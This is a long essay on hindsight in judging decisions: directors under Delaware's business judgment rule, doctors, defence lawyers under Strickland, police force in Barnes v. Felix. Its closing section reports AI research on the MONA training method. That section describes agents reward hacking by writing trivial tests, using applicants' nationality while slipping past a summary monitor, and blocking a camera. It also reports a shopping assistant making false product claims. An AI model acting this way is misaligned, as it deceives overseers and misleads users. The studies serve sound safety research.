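Chandler rejected this claim before trial in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009). Citigroup had a committee to oversee risk, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. The shareholders did not explain what was wrong with this system beyond pointing to the bank's large losses. Chandler thought the warning signs showed at most that the directors had made bad business decisions.

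He gave hindsight bias as one reason for caution. A huge loss may come from a bad decision or from a sound one that was unlucky, and he thought it almost impossible for a court to tell which. After nearly any failed decision, someone can also point to signs that came before it. If directors are liable for not foreseeing the crash, he asked, why should they not also be liable for failing to profit from it? The question is fair, because anyone who found the warnings conclusive could have made a fortune by betting against subprime mortgages.

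Chandler also distinguished business risk from misconduct. A board should try to prevent all fraud, but a bank makes money by taking financial risks, so a court that punished "excessive" risk would have to decide how much risk was right. In the same month, another Delaware judge allowed shareholders of the insurer AIG to continue a lawsuit on the company's behalf against its executives. Those shareholders had alleged widespread fraud involving senior managers, although they also faced an easier legal test at that stage than the Citigroup shareholders had.

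The distinction is sensible, but the ruling does not show that Citigroup's directors were careful. Chandler heard no witnesses, and the bank's charter exempted directors from damages for carelessness. The shareholders therefore had to allege specific facts suggesting bad faith, so even grossly negligent directors could have won the same ruling. The one surviving claim concerned the multimillion-dollar package the board gave chief executive Charles Prince when he retired during the crisis.

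### Why liability makes directors timid

Allen gave the best-known argument for this leniency in *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996). Directors usually own a tiny part of the company, so they receive little of the profit when a risk succeeds. If a court held them liable when a risk failed, they could owe the whole loss.

This example, which is not Allen's, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the directors together own 1% of a company that can invest $100 million. The investment has a 60% chance of making a profit of $150 million and a 40% chance of losing everything, so on average it gains $50 million. The directors' share of that gain is $500,000. Suppose also that if the investment fails, there is a 2% chance that a court will make them repay the loss. Their expected cost is 0.4 × 0.02 × $100 million, or $800,000, so they would do better to refuse. They would lose money on average if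 the chance of liability were anything above 1.25%.

The problem is less extreme for real directors, who have insurance and could rarely pay $100 million, but they have other reasons for caution. *In Defense of Delaware's Business Judgment Rule* (Truth on the Market, 2011) explains that shareholders can spread their money across many companies, while a manager can generally work for only one. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies wants each of them to take good risks, because the gains will usually outweigh the losses. A manager whose only employer goes bankrupt has nothing to offset the loss. This argument largely fits the trustees Rachlinski described, who kept to safe investments because they had to make up losses on anything else.

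Engert and Goldlücke (2013), in *Why agents need discretion*, modeled the argument mathematically. A manager chooses between a safe project, which leaves profits unchanged, and a risky one, which succeeds or fails. The shareholders care only about the average result, but the manager dislikes risk. With some effort, the manager can learn the probability that the risky project will succeed. If success would gain $30 million and failure would lose $20 million, for example, the project is worth choosing when that probability is above 20/(30 + 20), or 40%.

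If the risky project fails, the shareholders can sue. In the main version of the model, the court can see perfectly whether the manager made the effort to become informed, but it estimates the probability of success with error. Suppose the true probability was 50%, so the manager chose correctly. Suppose also that the court finds the manager liable if its estimate is below 40%, and that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The court will wrongly find the manager liable in about 16% of the cases where the project fails. Since half of such projects fail, the manager has about an 8% chance of paying damages for a good decision. If the court's errors are twice as large, the chance is about 15%.

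The best rule depends on how the company pays the manager. A manager with a fixed salary gains nothing when a risky project succeeds, so even a slight chance of liability makes the safe project more attractive. If the manager receives a salary plus a fixed share of profits, the best rule is to impose liability for failing to become informed but never for the choice itself. Bonuses and share options can reward risk-taking enough to offset the fear of a lawsuit. In that case, some liability for bad choices is worthwhile, but only if the court is accurate enough.

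Engert and Goldlücke also find that courts should not impose liability for bad choices on people who can inform themselves with very little effort. They apply this to outside directors, who attend a few board meetings a year and rely on information from others. In their model, a court with hindsight bias should compensate by applying a lower standard of care, but they doubt that judges could do this reliably.

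The model supports the structure of Delaware's rule, under which courts review how directors prepared for a decision but not the decision itself. It does not show that courts are inaccurate enough to justify the rule, and Engert and Goldlücke say that evidence has to settle this. They suggest that specialised courts might judge even difficult business decisions well. The Court of Chancery is a specialised court, so its doubts about its own ability to judge such decisions are a little less convincing. German courts seem much less deferential to directors, so complete deference is not the only workable approach. The model also leaves out conflicts of interest. Liability may be useful when a manager personally benefits from the risky project, because the manager needs no encouragement to choose it.

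### Diligence for show

If courts examine only how directors prepared for a decision, directors have an incentive to prepare only for show. A chief executive who has already decided can still hire advisers, schedule three meetings and have the minutes record a thorough discussion. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, though the experts may be working for the managers who want the deal. Trans Union's directors could have avoided much of their legal trouble by paying an investment bank for an opinion that $55 a share was fair.

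Engert and Goldlücke recognise that courts may struggle to tell real diligence from a pretence. They show that their main results still hold if a court can set a standard under which it never condemns a manager who made the effort and catches enough of those who did not. That condition is demanding, because a report that helped directors decide may look the same in the file as one commissioned afterwards to justify the decision. Directors may learn something even from a report they read only for show, but extensive documentation is weaker evidence of care when everyone knows that courts reward it.

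Company records are often the only way for shareholders to find out what happened. The Disney shareholders' earlier complaint failed, and they wrote the successful one after using their legal right to inspect the company's documents. In 2025, Delaware legislation limited that right mainly to formal materials such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. This made it harder for shareholders to obtain informal emails, which are more likely to reveal that a decision was settled before the meeting and the diligence was staged.

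Critics also object that the rule leaves directors almost unaccountable. Allen acknowledged in *Gagliardi* that the theoretical exception for "egregious" decisions had never led to an award of damages in Delaware.

Defenders of the rule usually reply that courts can ignore results partly because investors and employers hold directors and managers accountable for them. Poor results can lower a manager's pay, attract a hostile takeover or make it difficult to find another job. This argument is weaker when the board also controls the consequences of failure. Ovitz lost his job at Disney but left with $130 million, and shareholders blamed Citigroup's losses on the same board that approved Prince's retirement package.

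### Why doctors have no such rule

Chandler took his definition of hindsight bias from Arkes and Schipani's *Medical Malpractice v. The Business Judgment Rule* (1994), which compares how the law protects doctors and directors from being judged in hindsight. For malpractice cases, Arkes and Schipani recommended splitting the trial, which Peters also favours, rather than creating a version of the business judgment rule for doctors.

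A few states have a similar-sounding rule for doctors. Singleterry and Riveles (2009), in *Exercise of Medical Judgment or Deviation from the Standard of Care?*, describe a "medical judgment rule" that New Jersey judges explain to juries. New York allows the "error in judgment" instruction only for a doctor's choices, not for mistakes in carrying out a procedure, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent* (2015). These rules protect doctors much less than the business judgment rule protects directors. A doctor must still meet the ordinary standard of care, and a jury can find a choice unreasonable however carefully the doctor made it.

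Two of the main arguments for protecting directors apply equally well to doctors. Hindsight bias affects judgments of both, and fear of a lawsuit can make surgeons as timid as boards. Treating directors and doctors differently therefore requires some other justification.

One difference is that courts have a better standard for judging doctors than for judging directors. Thousands of doctors treat the same disease, so an expert can say what competent ones usually do, but there is no customary answer to whether Disney should have hired Ovitz. In Engert and Goldlücke's terms, a court can see more clearly whether a medical decision was good, so liability for bad choices is more useful and people who choose well have less reason to fear it.

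Patients also cannot spread their risks, because each has only one body, while an investor can lose everything in one company and still make money overall. Investors can sell their shares, vote against the directors or refuse to approve a charter that exempts the directors from damages, but someone who arrives at a hospital unconscious has no such choices.

Directors' mistakes also tend to cause a different kind of harm from doctors' mistakes. Rhee (2013), in *The Tort Foundation of Duty of Care and Business Judgment*, points out that courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. Many financial losses are not losses to society. If a company pays $10 million too much for a rival, the rival's owners are $10 million richer, but nobody gains when a patient is paralysed. Rhee argues that negligence law, properly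 understood, would therefore give directors much the same protection as the business judgment rule. On this view, the rule is not a special exception for directors that the law unfairly denies to doctors.

These differences justify a stricter rule for ordinary medical care, but they are less persuasive when a doctor tries something new, because no custom protects the doctor and the court has no clear standard to apply. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes Laakmann's proposal to shield some treatment decisions with a rule borrowed from the business judgment rule, so that fear of lawsuits does not discourage innovation. *Treating Medical Malpractice Claims under a Variant of the Business Judgment Rule* (O'Connell and Boutros, 2002) proposes adapting the rule for malpractice claims more generally. The case for Laakmann's version is stronger, because routine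 treatment already has a workable standard.

Even if the full business judgment rule applied to doctors, many malpractice cases would still not be decided automatically in the doctor's favour. Paul Fergen's family complained that his doctor had not ordered an ultrasound, and Anil Appukuttan complained that nobody had measured the pressure in his leg. Both alleged that their doctors decided without information they could easily have obtained, much like the complaint that succeeded against Trans Union's directors. But under the rule the plaintiffs would have had to prove gross negligence, and a doctor who overlooks one useful test has rarely departed that far from proper care.

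## Defence lawyers and police officers: two US Supreme Court tests

Patients and shareholders usually sue for money, but a convicted prisoner who blames a defence lawyer wants a new trial or sentence. A court therefore has to ask whether better work by the lawyer might have changed the result. The US Supreme Court set the test in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), where it interpreted the constitutional right to a lawyer as a right to an effective one.

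Over ten days in September 1976, a man named Washington committed three murders and a series of other violent crimes in Florida. The state appointed an experienced criminal lawyer, whose advice Washington repeatedly ignored. He confessed to two of the murders, gave up his right to a jury and pleaded guilty to all charges.

The lawyer felt hopeless about avoiding a death sentence. He talked to Washington and telephoned Washington's wife and mother, but he did not look for other character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. He also had tactical reasons for doing so little. The judge had told Washington that he respected people who admit responsibility, so the lawyer relied on Washington's remorse. By offering no new evidence about Washington's state of mind, the lawyer kept the prosecution from cross-examining Washington about it or calling its own psychiatrists. He also kept Washington's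 criminal record out of the hearing. The judge sentenced Washington to death for each murder.

Washington later produced statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him. He also had two expert reports that described him as "chronically frustrated and depressed" about money.

### Was the lawyer careless, and did it matter?

Under *Strickland*, a prisoner must prove that the lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness, based on the profession's norms. The prisoner must also show prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors.

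Everyone who claims that their defence lawyer was inadequate has already lost, and the Supreme Court thought it "all too easy" to conclude that a failed defence was unreasonable. It told judges to make every effort to eliminate hindsight and to presume strongly that the lawyer acted reasonably. Tactical choices that follow a thorough investigation are "virtually unchallengeable". If the lawyer investigated less, the choice is reasonable only to the extent that it was reasonable to limit the investigation. Courts scrutinise the lawyer's preparation more than the final choice, as they do with company directors, but a prisoner, unlike someone suing a director, doesn't have to prove gross negligence.

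To decide whether there was prejudice, a judge must look at the result and at evidence that emerged afterwards, such as Washington's 14 statements. The Court defined a reasonable probability as one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome", which can be less than 50%.

Suppose that 100 defendants face similar evidence. Juries would acquit 30 of them if their lawyers were competent, but acquit only 10 because their lawyers are careless. If carelessness never helps a defendant, 20 of the 90 convicted (22%) would have been acquitted with competent lawyers. Nobody can tell which 20, so a court that required a different result to be more likely than not would uphold all 90 convictions. The Supreme Court gave no figure, so it is unclear whether a 22% chance of acquittal would be enough to overturn a conviction.

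Both parts of the test are necessary. If only the result mattered, a court could order a new trial whenever an uncalled witness might have helped, even if the lawyer had sensibly decided that calling the witness was too risky. A careless mistake that had no effect would overturn a sound verdict if courts looked only at conduct. Negligence law separates breach from causation for similar reasons.

The Court also tried to keep luck from affecting the second part of the test. Judges must assume that a reasonable person decided the original case, and ignore whether the actual judge was unusually harsh or lenient. A lawyer may still plan around a particular judge's views, as Washington's lawyer did.

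Washington lost on both parts of the test. The Court thought his lawyer's strategy was reasonable. It also thought the new evidence would have made little difference and might have let in his criminal record. Eight of the nine justices accepted the test, although one, Justice Brennan, would have overturned the sentence because he opposed the death penalty in all cases.

### Skipping the question of conduct

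Judges do not have to answer both questions. The Court said they should reject a claim for lack of prejudice when that is easier, which it expected to be often, because the purpose of such a claim is "not to grade counsel's performance".

This saves time and spares lawyers a judgment that hindsight might distort. But a court may never say whether the lawyer's conduct was acceptable. Suppose a lawyer never interviews witnesses, and 45 of the lawyer's 50 convicted clients faced overwhelming evidence. Courts can reject claims from those 45 without mentioning the lack of interviews, so they may address it in five rulings at most. Other lawyers then get little guidance. The two patients paralysed in Chesterfield also lost, but Denning told hospitals in his judgment what they would have to do in future.

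The Court accepted this drawback, saying that the constitutional right exists to ensure fair trials, not to improve the quality of lawyers' work. Some other body therefore has to find and correct careless lawyers whose clients would have lost anyway.

Courts presume prejudice in a few situations. One is when a defendant had no lawyer at all, because harm is then so likely that checking each case is not worth the effort. A more limited presumption applies when a conflict of interest actually affected the lawyer's work.

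### When the evidence of guilt looks strong

The test offers least protection to defendants who seem most clearly guilty. Justice Marshall, the only member of the Court to reject it, argued that the prosecution's case may look strong because the defence lawyer did poor work. Good lawyers can sometimes defeat "seemingly impregnable" cases, but a careless lawyer may never put the evidence needed to do so on the record. The prisoner then has to prove what effect that missing evidence would have had. Marshall also thought that guilty people are entitled to a fair trial, so he would have ordered a new trial whenever the lawyer's work was inadequate.

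Hindsight bias strengthens his first argument. It makes the defence seem bound to fail, which counts against the lawyer when judges assess the lawyer's conduct. It also makes the conviction seem bound to happen whatever the lawyer did, which counts against the prisoner when they assess prejudice. The Court warned judges about hindsight only in assessing the lawyer's conduct, and experiments show that judges are not immune to it.

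However, Marshall's remedy goes too far, because it would require new trials for errors that plainly changed nothing. The appeals court in Washington's case had taken a middle position, under which the prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the errors were harmless once a prisoner showed prejudice. This rule would lead to more retrials, but it would make the state bear some of the uncertainty that a poor defence creates.

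Marshall also complained that the word "reasonable" gives lawyers almost no guidance. For example, it leaves unclear whether to compare an overworked appointed lawyer with other appointed lawyers or with well-paid private ones. The majority feared that detailed rules would restrict tactics. Marshall agreed that lawyers need tactical freedom, but pointed out that tasks such as applying for bail or filing a notice of appeal could have uniform standards. He was right about these tasks, and a rule set in advance would also leave less room for hindsight.

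### Two seconds on a doorsill

Police officers often have much less time to decide than lawyers do. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a diabetic man named Graham felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out, which made a police officer suspicious, according to FindLaw. Graham later sued over the force police used on him.

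The Supreme Court held that judges must assess force from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, not with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". They must consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether they were resisting or fleeing. Judges must also allow for the split-second decisions officers often make, and disregard the officer's private motives.

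*Graham* did not settle how much of an encounter a court should examine. The Supreme Court took up that question in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). On 28 April 2016, Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston because his car had unpaid tolls. Barnes said that he did not have his licence and that his girlfriend had rented the car. Felix said he smelled marijuana and told him to get out. Barnes opened the door but restarted the engine. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn and shouted at Barnes to stop. Felix could not see inside because his head was above the roof. He fired two shots, the first of them two seconds after stepping onto the car, and killed Barnes.

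Barnes's mother sued. The trial court applied the "moment of threat" rule of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. Under this rule, a judge considers only whether the officer was in danger at the moment that led to the shooting. Felix was clinging to a moving car at that moment, so he won. The appeals court upheld the decision in 2024. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote its opinion, also wrote a separate one urging the Supreme Court to reject the rule. He said that if he could have considered the wider circumstances, he would have found the shooting unreasonable.

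The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule in May 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can change how a reasonable officer understands later ones. Considering those events can help either side. In *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped, but he had just fled for five minutes, sometimes at over 100 miles per hour, and was still trying to get away. The chase helped to justify shots that might otherwise have looked unnecessary.

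Courts that take a wider view still exclude what the officer learned later. Investigators found a loaded handgun under Barnes's seat, according to a ruling reprinted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Fomby and Fomby, 2026). The petition, written for Barnes's mother, says that another driver had run up the tolls. Felix knew neither fact when he fired, so a court cannot use the gun to justify the shooting or the mistake about the tolls to condemn it.

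### The same result on a wider view

The Supreme Court sent the case back, and in September 2025 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Felix again. Higginbotham, who wrote this opinion too, now found that Felix had faced only bad options and had acted reasonably both in stepping onto the car and in firing. He relied heavily on Justice Kavanaugh's separate Supreme Court opinion, which three other justices had joined. Kavanaugh argued that an officer cannot safely let a fleeing driver go, chase the car, shoot at its tires or jump onto it. He cited a study that found police chases had killed more than 500 bystanders between 2017 and 2022.

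Fomby and Fomby object that the ruling in effect allows police to shoot any driver who might flee. They also say that the court decided the case without full briefs or a hearing, although every party had told the court it was not well placed to do so. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian research group, also criticised the lack of new briefing.

The ruling describes the whole stop, including rush-hour traffic beside the car, but it relies on *Plumhoff* for its conclusion. In that case, the driver had already shown how dangerously he would drive. Barnes's car had been moving for only a few seconds, so the court had to predict the danger mostly from his leaving. This makes *Plumhoff* a weak basis for the ruling. The Supreme Court (2026) declined on 27 April to hear the mother's second appeal, which leaves the ruling in force but does not endorse its reasoning.

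Officers also have a defence called qualified immunity. Even if the force was unreasonable, they do not have to pay damages unless earlier law had clearly established that it was unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court applied the defence in March to a Vermont officer who had used a painful wristlock on a protester. As with prejudice in *Strickland*, judges may first decide whether the law was clearly established and never rule on whether the officer acted reasonably.

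### How far back to look

In *Barnes*, the Supreme Court required courts to use earlier events as context for judging the shot. It did not decide whether an officer's earlier choices can also count against him, as when Felix created the danger by jumping onto the car.

Appeals courts had already disagreed about whether an officer's part in creating the danger matters, as a footnote in the Fifth Circuit's new ruling shows. The Sixth Circuit had said that deadly force may be excessive if officers unreasonably put themselves in harm's way, while the Fourth Circuit had said that their part in creating the danger was irrelevant. In 2017 the Supreme Court rejected a Ninth Circuit rule that could make officers liable for otherwise reasonable force if they had provoked the confrontation by violating the Constitution, but it did not settle the broader question.

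Looking only at the last moment can make a reckless approach seem blameless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 drivers start to pull away from officers. If the officers stand back, one of the drivers goes on to kill someone. If they jump onto the cars, they end up in mortal danger 20 times and shoot 20 drivers dead. Each shot may be reasonable when the officer fires, but a court that judges only the shots will overlook that jumping led to 20 deaths and prevented one. Kavanaugh would reply that more drivers will flee if they know that officers stand back, so standing back does more harm than it first appears.

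*Looking Beyond the Moment of Threat*, a Louisiana law review article, explains why the jump matters. Barnes had decided to flee before Felix jumped, so the jump did not cause the flight. But Barnes probably had no chance to stop the car and end the danger in the two seconds before Felix fired.

Looking too far back creates the opposite problem, because almost any disaster follows a long series of choices. If Felix had ignored the tolls, Barnes would not have died that afternoon, but a stop over tolls very rarely ends in a shooting. Hindsight can also distort the reviewer's judgment of each additional choice. If a reviewer wrongly condemns 5% of reasonable decisions, and the errors are independent, an officer who makes ten reasonable decisions has about a 40% chance of being blamed for at least one. Designers of AI agents face a related choice when they decide how many of an agent's steps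 to optimise together.

A court can avoid much of this by judging each important decision separately, using only what the officer knew at the time. It would ask whether a reasonable officer would have jumped onto the car, given a toll violation, a smell of marijuana and a driver who was leaving, and then whether a reasonable officer already on the car would have fired. Felix's lawyers argued that an officer does not lose the right to self-defence by making a mistake. That is a good reason not to condemn the shot because of the jump, but it does not excuse the jump.

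Under *Strickland*, courts already judge lawyers in roughly this way. A lawyer who arrives at a hearing with no witnesses cannot call any, so a court that looked only at the hearing would find nothing to criticise. Courts therefore consider whether the earlier decision to stop looking for witnesses was reasonable at the time.

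## Training an AI agent on approval: the MONA experiments

An AI agent's overseer has far more influence over later behaviour than a court does, because training directly adjusts the agent according to the overseer's ratings. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A training algorithm then makes actions that earned high rewards more likely, and the process repeats many thousands of times. An outcome reward depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. The overseer doesn't have to understand how the agent achieved it, so the agent may learn a way of scoring well that nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls a simulated boat that sped in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing its race.

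### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an alternative, the approval-directed agent. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, such an agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, and passes over a brilliant move if the overseer would not see why it was good.

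Christiano accepted this limit because he thought mistakes would do less damage. If a tired overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent does mediocre work, whereas an agent pursuing a badly specified goal may work hard against its users and hide what it is doing.

The rating scale matters too. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. The overseer can prevent this by making the ratings reflect the stakes, as Judge Hand's formula does. If a needless detour gets 0.999 and driving onto a collapsing bridge gets 0, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999, above the 0.99 for driving across, and the agent takes the detour.

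*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* presents a similar idea, which Holden Karnofsky credited mainly to Christiano, as a modest safety measure rather than a complete solution.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted because it optimizes one step at a time, but the overseer looks ahead when giving approval.

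Let rₜ be the reward for step t. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the last step)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

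The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. Under ordinary training, the reward for the second step also reinforces the first. MONA removes this effect, so the agent learns to disable the sensor only if the overseer approves of that step or the step earns an immediate reward.

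Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can affect that thing, and through it the quantity that the agent learns to maximise. At step t, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current state and reward and all later ones, whereas a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. In the proof, an action changes the next state, which changes the one after that, and so on to the final reward, but the later rewards are not part of what a MONA agent maximises at step t.

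The theorem leaves the agent with a reason to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a useless action look promising. It is also limited to incentives and does not guarantee behaviour, so an agent could still stumble into a multi-step hack if each step happened to look good by itself.

Two further results show that short-sighted training can still produce a good agent. If the approval equals the total future reward that the best possible agent would earn after the action, MONA finds the best possible behaviour. If it instead equals the total future reward that a human expert would earn by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In both cases the overseer has to know these values, and this is the main difficulty in practice.

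### Easy tests

Farquhar and colleagues ran two experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, each involving two steps. They gave the ordinary and MONA agents the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could affect what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the coding experiment, the agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for a solution. Another language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 on validity and correctness, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its main reward was the proportion of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers kept 500 of the 1,149 problems for evaluation.

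The ordinary agent learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. That list is already in order, so a program could pass by returning it unchanged, and the agent wrote one that did. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs for each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but their programs did worse on good tests the researchers had kept back.

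An example with invented scores shows why. The reward for writing tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9, and that the agent's program would pass 70% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. An ordinary agent's total reward is 0.79 with thorough tests and 1.09 with trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. When a MONA agent learns to write tests, only the reward for the tests counts, which is 0.09 either way, so training does not favor trivial tests.

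It has no incentive to write thorough tests either, so its good results depended partly on how the model already tended to write tests. The researchers also had to tell the model that it was a "bad programmer", because it normally solved such problems too well for training to improve it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what each method encourages than of how often coding agents would cheat in practice.

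Rewarding each step separately was not enough to prevent hacking. The ordinary agent also received a score for its tests, and it learned to write tests that scored well and made the next step easy. Company directors who prepare only for show do something similar.

### Loan decisions

The second experiment tested whether an agent would evade a monitor. The agent read a fictional loan application and wrote a summary of the relevant facts. A second model read the summary and penalized the agent if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary.

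The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3), so a higher average was a sign that the agent was using nationality.

The ordinary agents scored above that limit, although the monitor almost never penalised them. To find out why, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the same decision as the correct one. The ordinary agents then did much worse, so their decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agents scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality, and the change did not affect them. The researchers trained five agents with each method.

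The ordinary agents might have concealed what they were doing even without the monitor in training. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and the result was much the same. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

### A blocked camera

The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a simple grid world, usually four squares by four, that let the researchers study longer plans. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going into the hole. The designers want the agent to deliver one box, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can deliver two.

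Blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward. The task lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra moves subtract less than half a point, while the second box adds a full point. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA agents that looked only one step ahead did not. MONA also corrected an agent that started out blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

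The researchers calculated the approval from a program that already behaved as they wanted, then added random errors to imitate a less reliable overseer. With larger errors, the agent had to plan more steps ahead to do the task well, but even with large errors, some planning length worked without hacking. This is encouraging, but random errors are a mild test, because a real overseer is likely to make the same mistake repeatedly and an agent can learn to exploit it.

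Farquhar and colleagues also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried collusion but never settled on it, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

### When approval includes the outcome

The most important result for the choice between foresight and hindsight came from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers gave the summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learned, and let it decide on the loan. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary, instead of a model's rating. The agent still learned one step at a time, but reward hacking returned, and nationality again affected the decisions.

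Using a frozen model stops the agent from coordinating with its later self, but the agent can still learn which summaries lead the frozen model to high-scoring decisions. The short planning horizon gave no protection because the approval for the first step already reflected the result of the second. This was hindsight approval because the rating came after a simulated consequence.

A bad result can mislead a jury because careful people are sometimes unlucky. In training an AI agent, luck tends to average out over thousands of examples. The problem in the loan experiment was the outcome score itself, which rewarded decisions based on nationality, so more training would only have taught the agent to exploit it better. This comparison suggests that an overseer should worry less about one unlucky result than about a flaw in how it measures results.

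Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *RLHS* that hindsight can also make an agent more honest. They trained shopping assistants to advise customers about products whose features only the assistant could see. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulation showed whether the purchase met the customer's needs. A larger language model played the customers and gave the ratings during training.

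Two hundred people then tried the assistants. Each person's result counted as −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price. The average was −0.16 with the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 0.43 with the one trained on hindsight ratings. Regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second. But before people learned whether their purchase was suitable, they were about equally satisfied with both, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5.

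Immediate ratings rewarded the assistant for raising customers' hopes. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the one trained on hindsight ratings said that none did. The simulator used the products' real features, so a false claim could not improve the simulated purchase.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery and false claims are single-step hacks, which MONA was never meant to prevent. They would keep foresight approval and use other methods to help the overseer catch such claims.

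The two findings are compatible. The shopping assistant knew things that the customer could not check, and Baron and Hershey thought a result could be a fair guide to the quality of a decision in such cases. The result was also the right thing to measure because the customer wanted an 8K screen, unlike in the loan experiment, where it was the wrong measure. Hindsight approval therefore looks most useful when the overseer lacks information and the agent cannot manipulate the measure of success. Showing the rater the product specifications might have exposed the false claims without a simulated purchase, but Liang and colleagues did not test this.

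### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves the action if it would help them.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
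4. The overseer finishes the task themselves, in a realistic simulator or the real world, and bases the approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases the approval on the consequences.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates the approval from the final reward, exactly as ordinary training would.

They expect safety to fall along the list because approval depends increasingly on outcomes. An overseer who relies on their own prediction approves an action only if they can see why it would help, while one who judges by the outcome can approve an action without noticing why it led to that outcome. Approval based on outcomes also lets the agent discover better strategies, so measured reward should generally rise as safety falls.

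Asking the overseer to imagine finishing the task themselves is very restrictive, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that asking the overseer to predict the value of the agent's action will often be best, and they used this kind of approval in their main language model experiments.

A prediction market can lead an overseer to reward a hack even though nobody has seen the outcome. In the loan task, a trader might notice that a summary reveals nationality, correctly predict a high score, and bet on it. The overseer would see only the high prediction and reward the hack without understanding it. Hiding the result from the overseer is therefore not enough if an accurate forecast supplies the same information. Even an ordinary overseer's predictions depend partly on how similar actions turned out in the past.

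An overseer who finishes the task personally might unknowingly complete a hack if the agent's first step steers them towards it. In the loan experiment, the frozen model took the overseer's role. If the agent finishes the task in a simulator, it can learn any hack that works there, but not one that depends on features the simulator lacks. Using the real outcome lets the agent learn those hacks too and makes MONA equivalent to ordinary training.

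The order is mostly a prediction. The loan experiment compared a model's direct rating of the summary with approval based on a simulated result, and the difference was in the expected direction. Farquhar and colleagues left testing the full range in a realistic setting to later research.

### A learned overseer

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Nathan Heath first analysed data that Google DeepMind had released from the grid world. Ordinary training produced an agent that hacked 91.5% of the time and did what the designers wanted 7.7% of the time. MONA with exact approval produced no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the published result but come from the original training runs, so they are not an independent replication.

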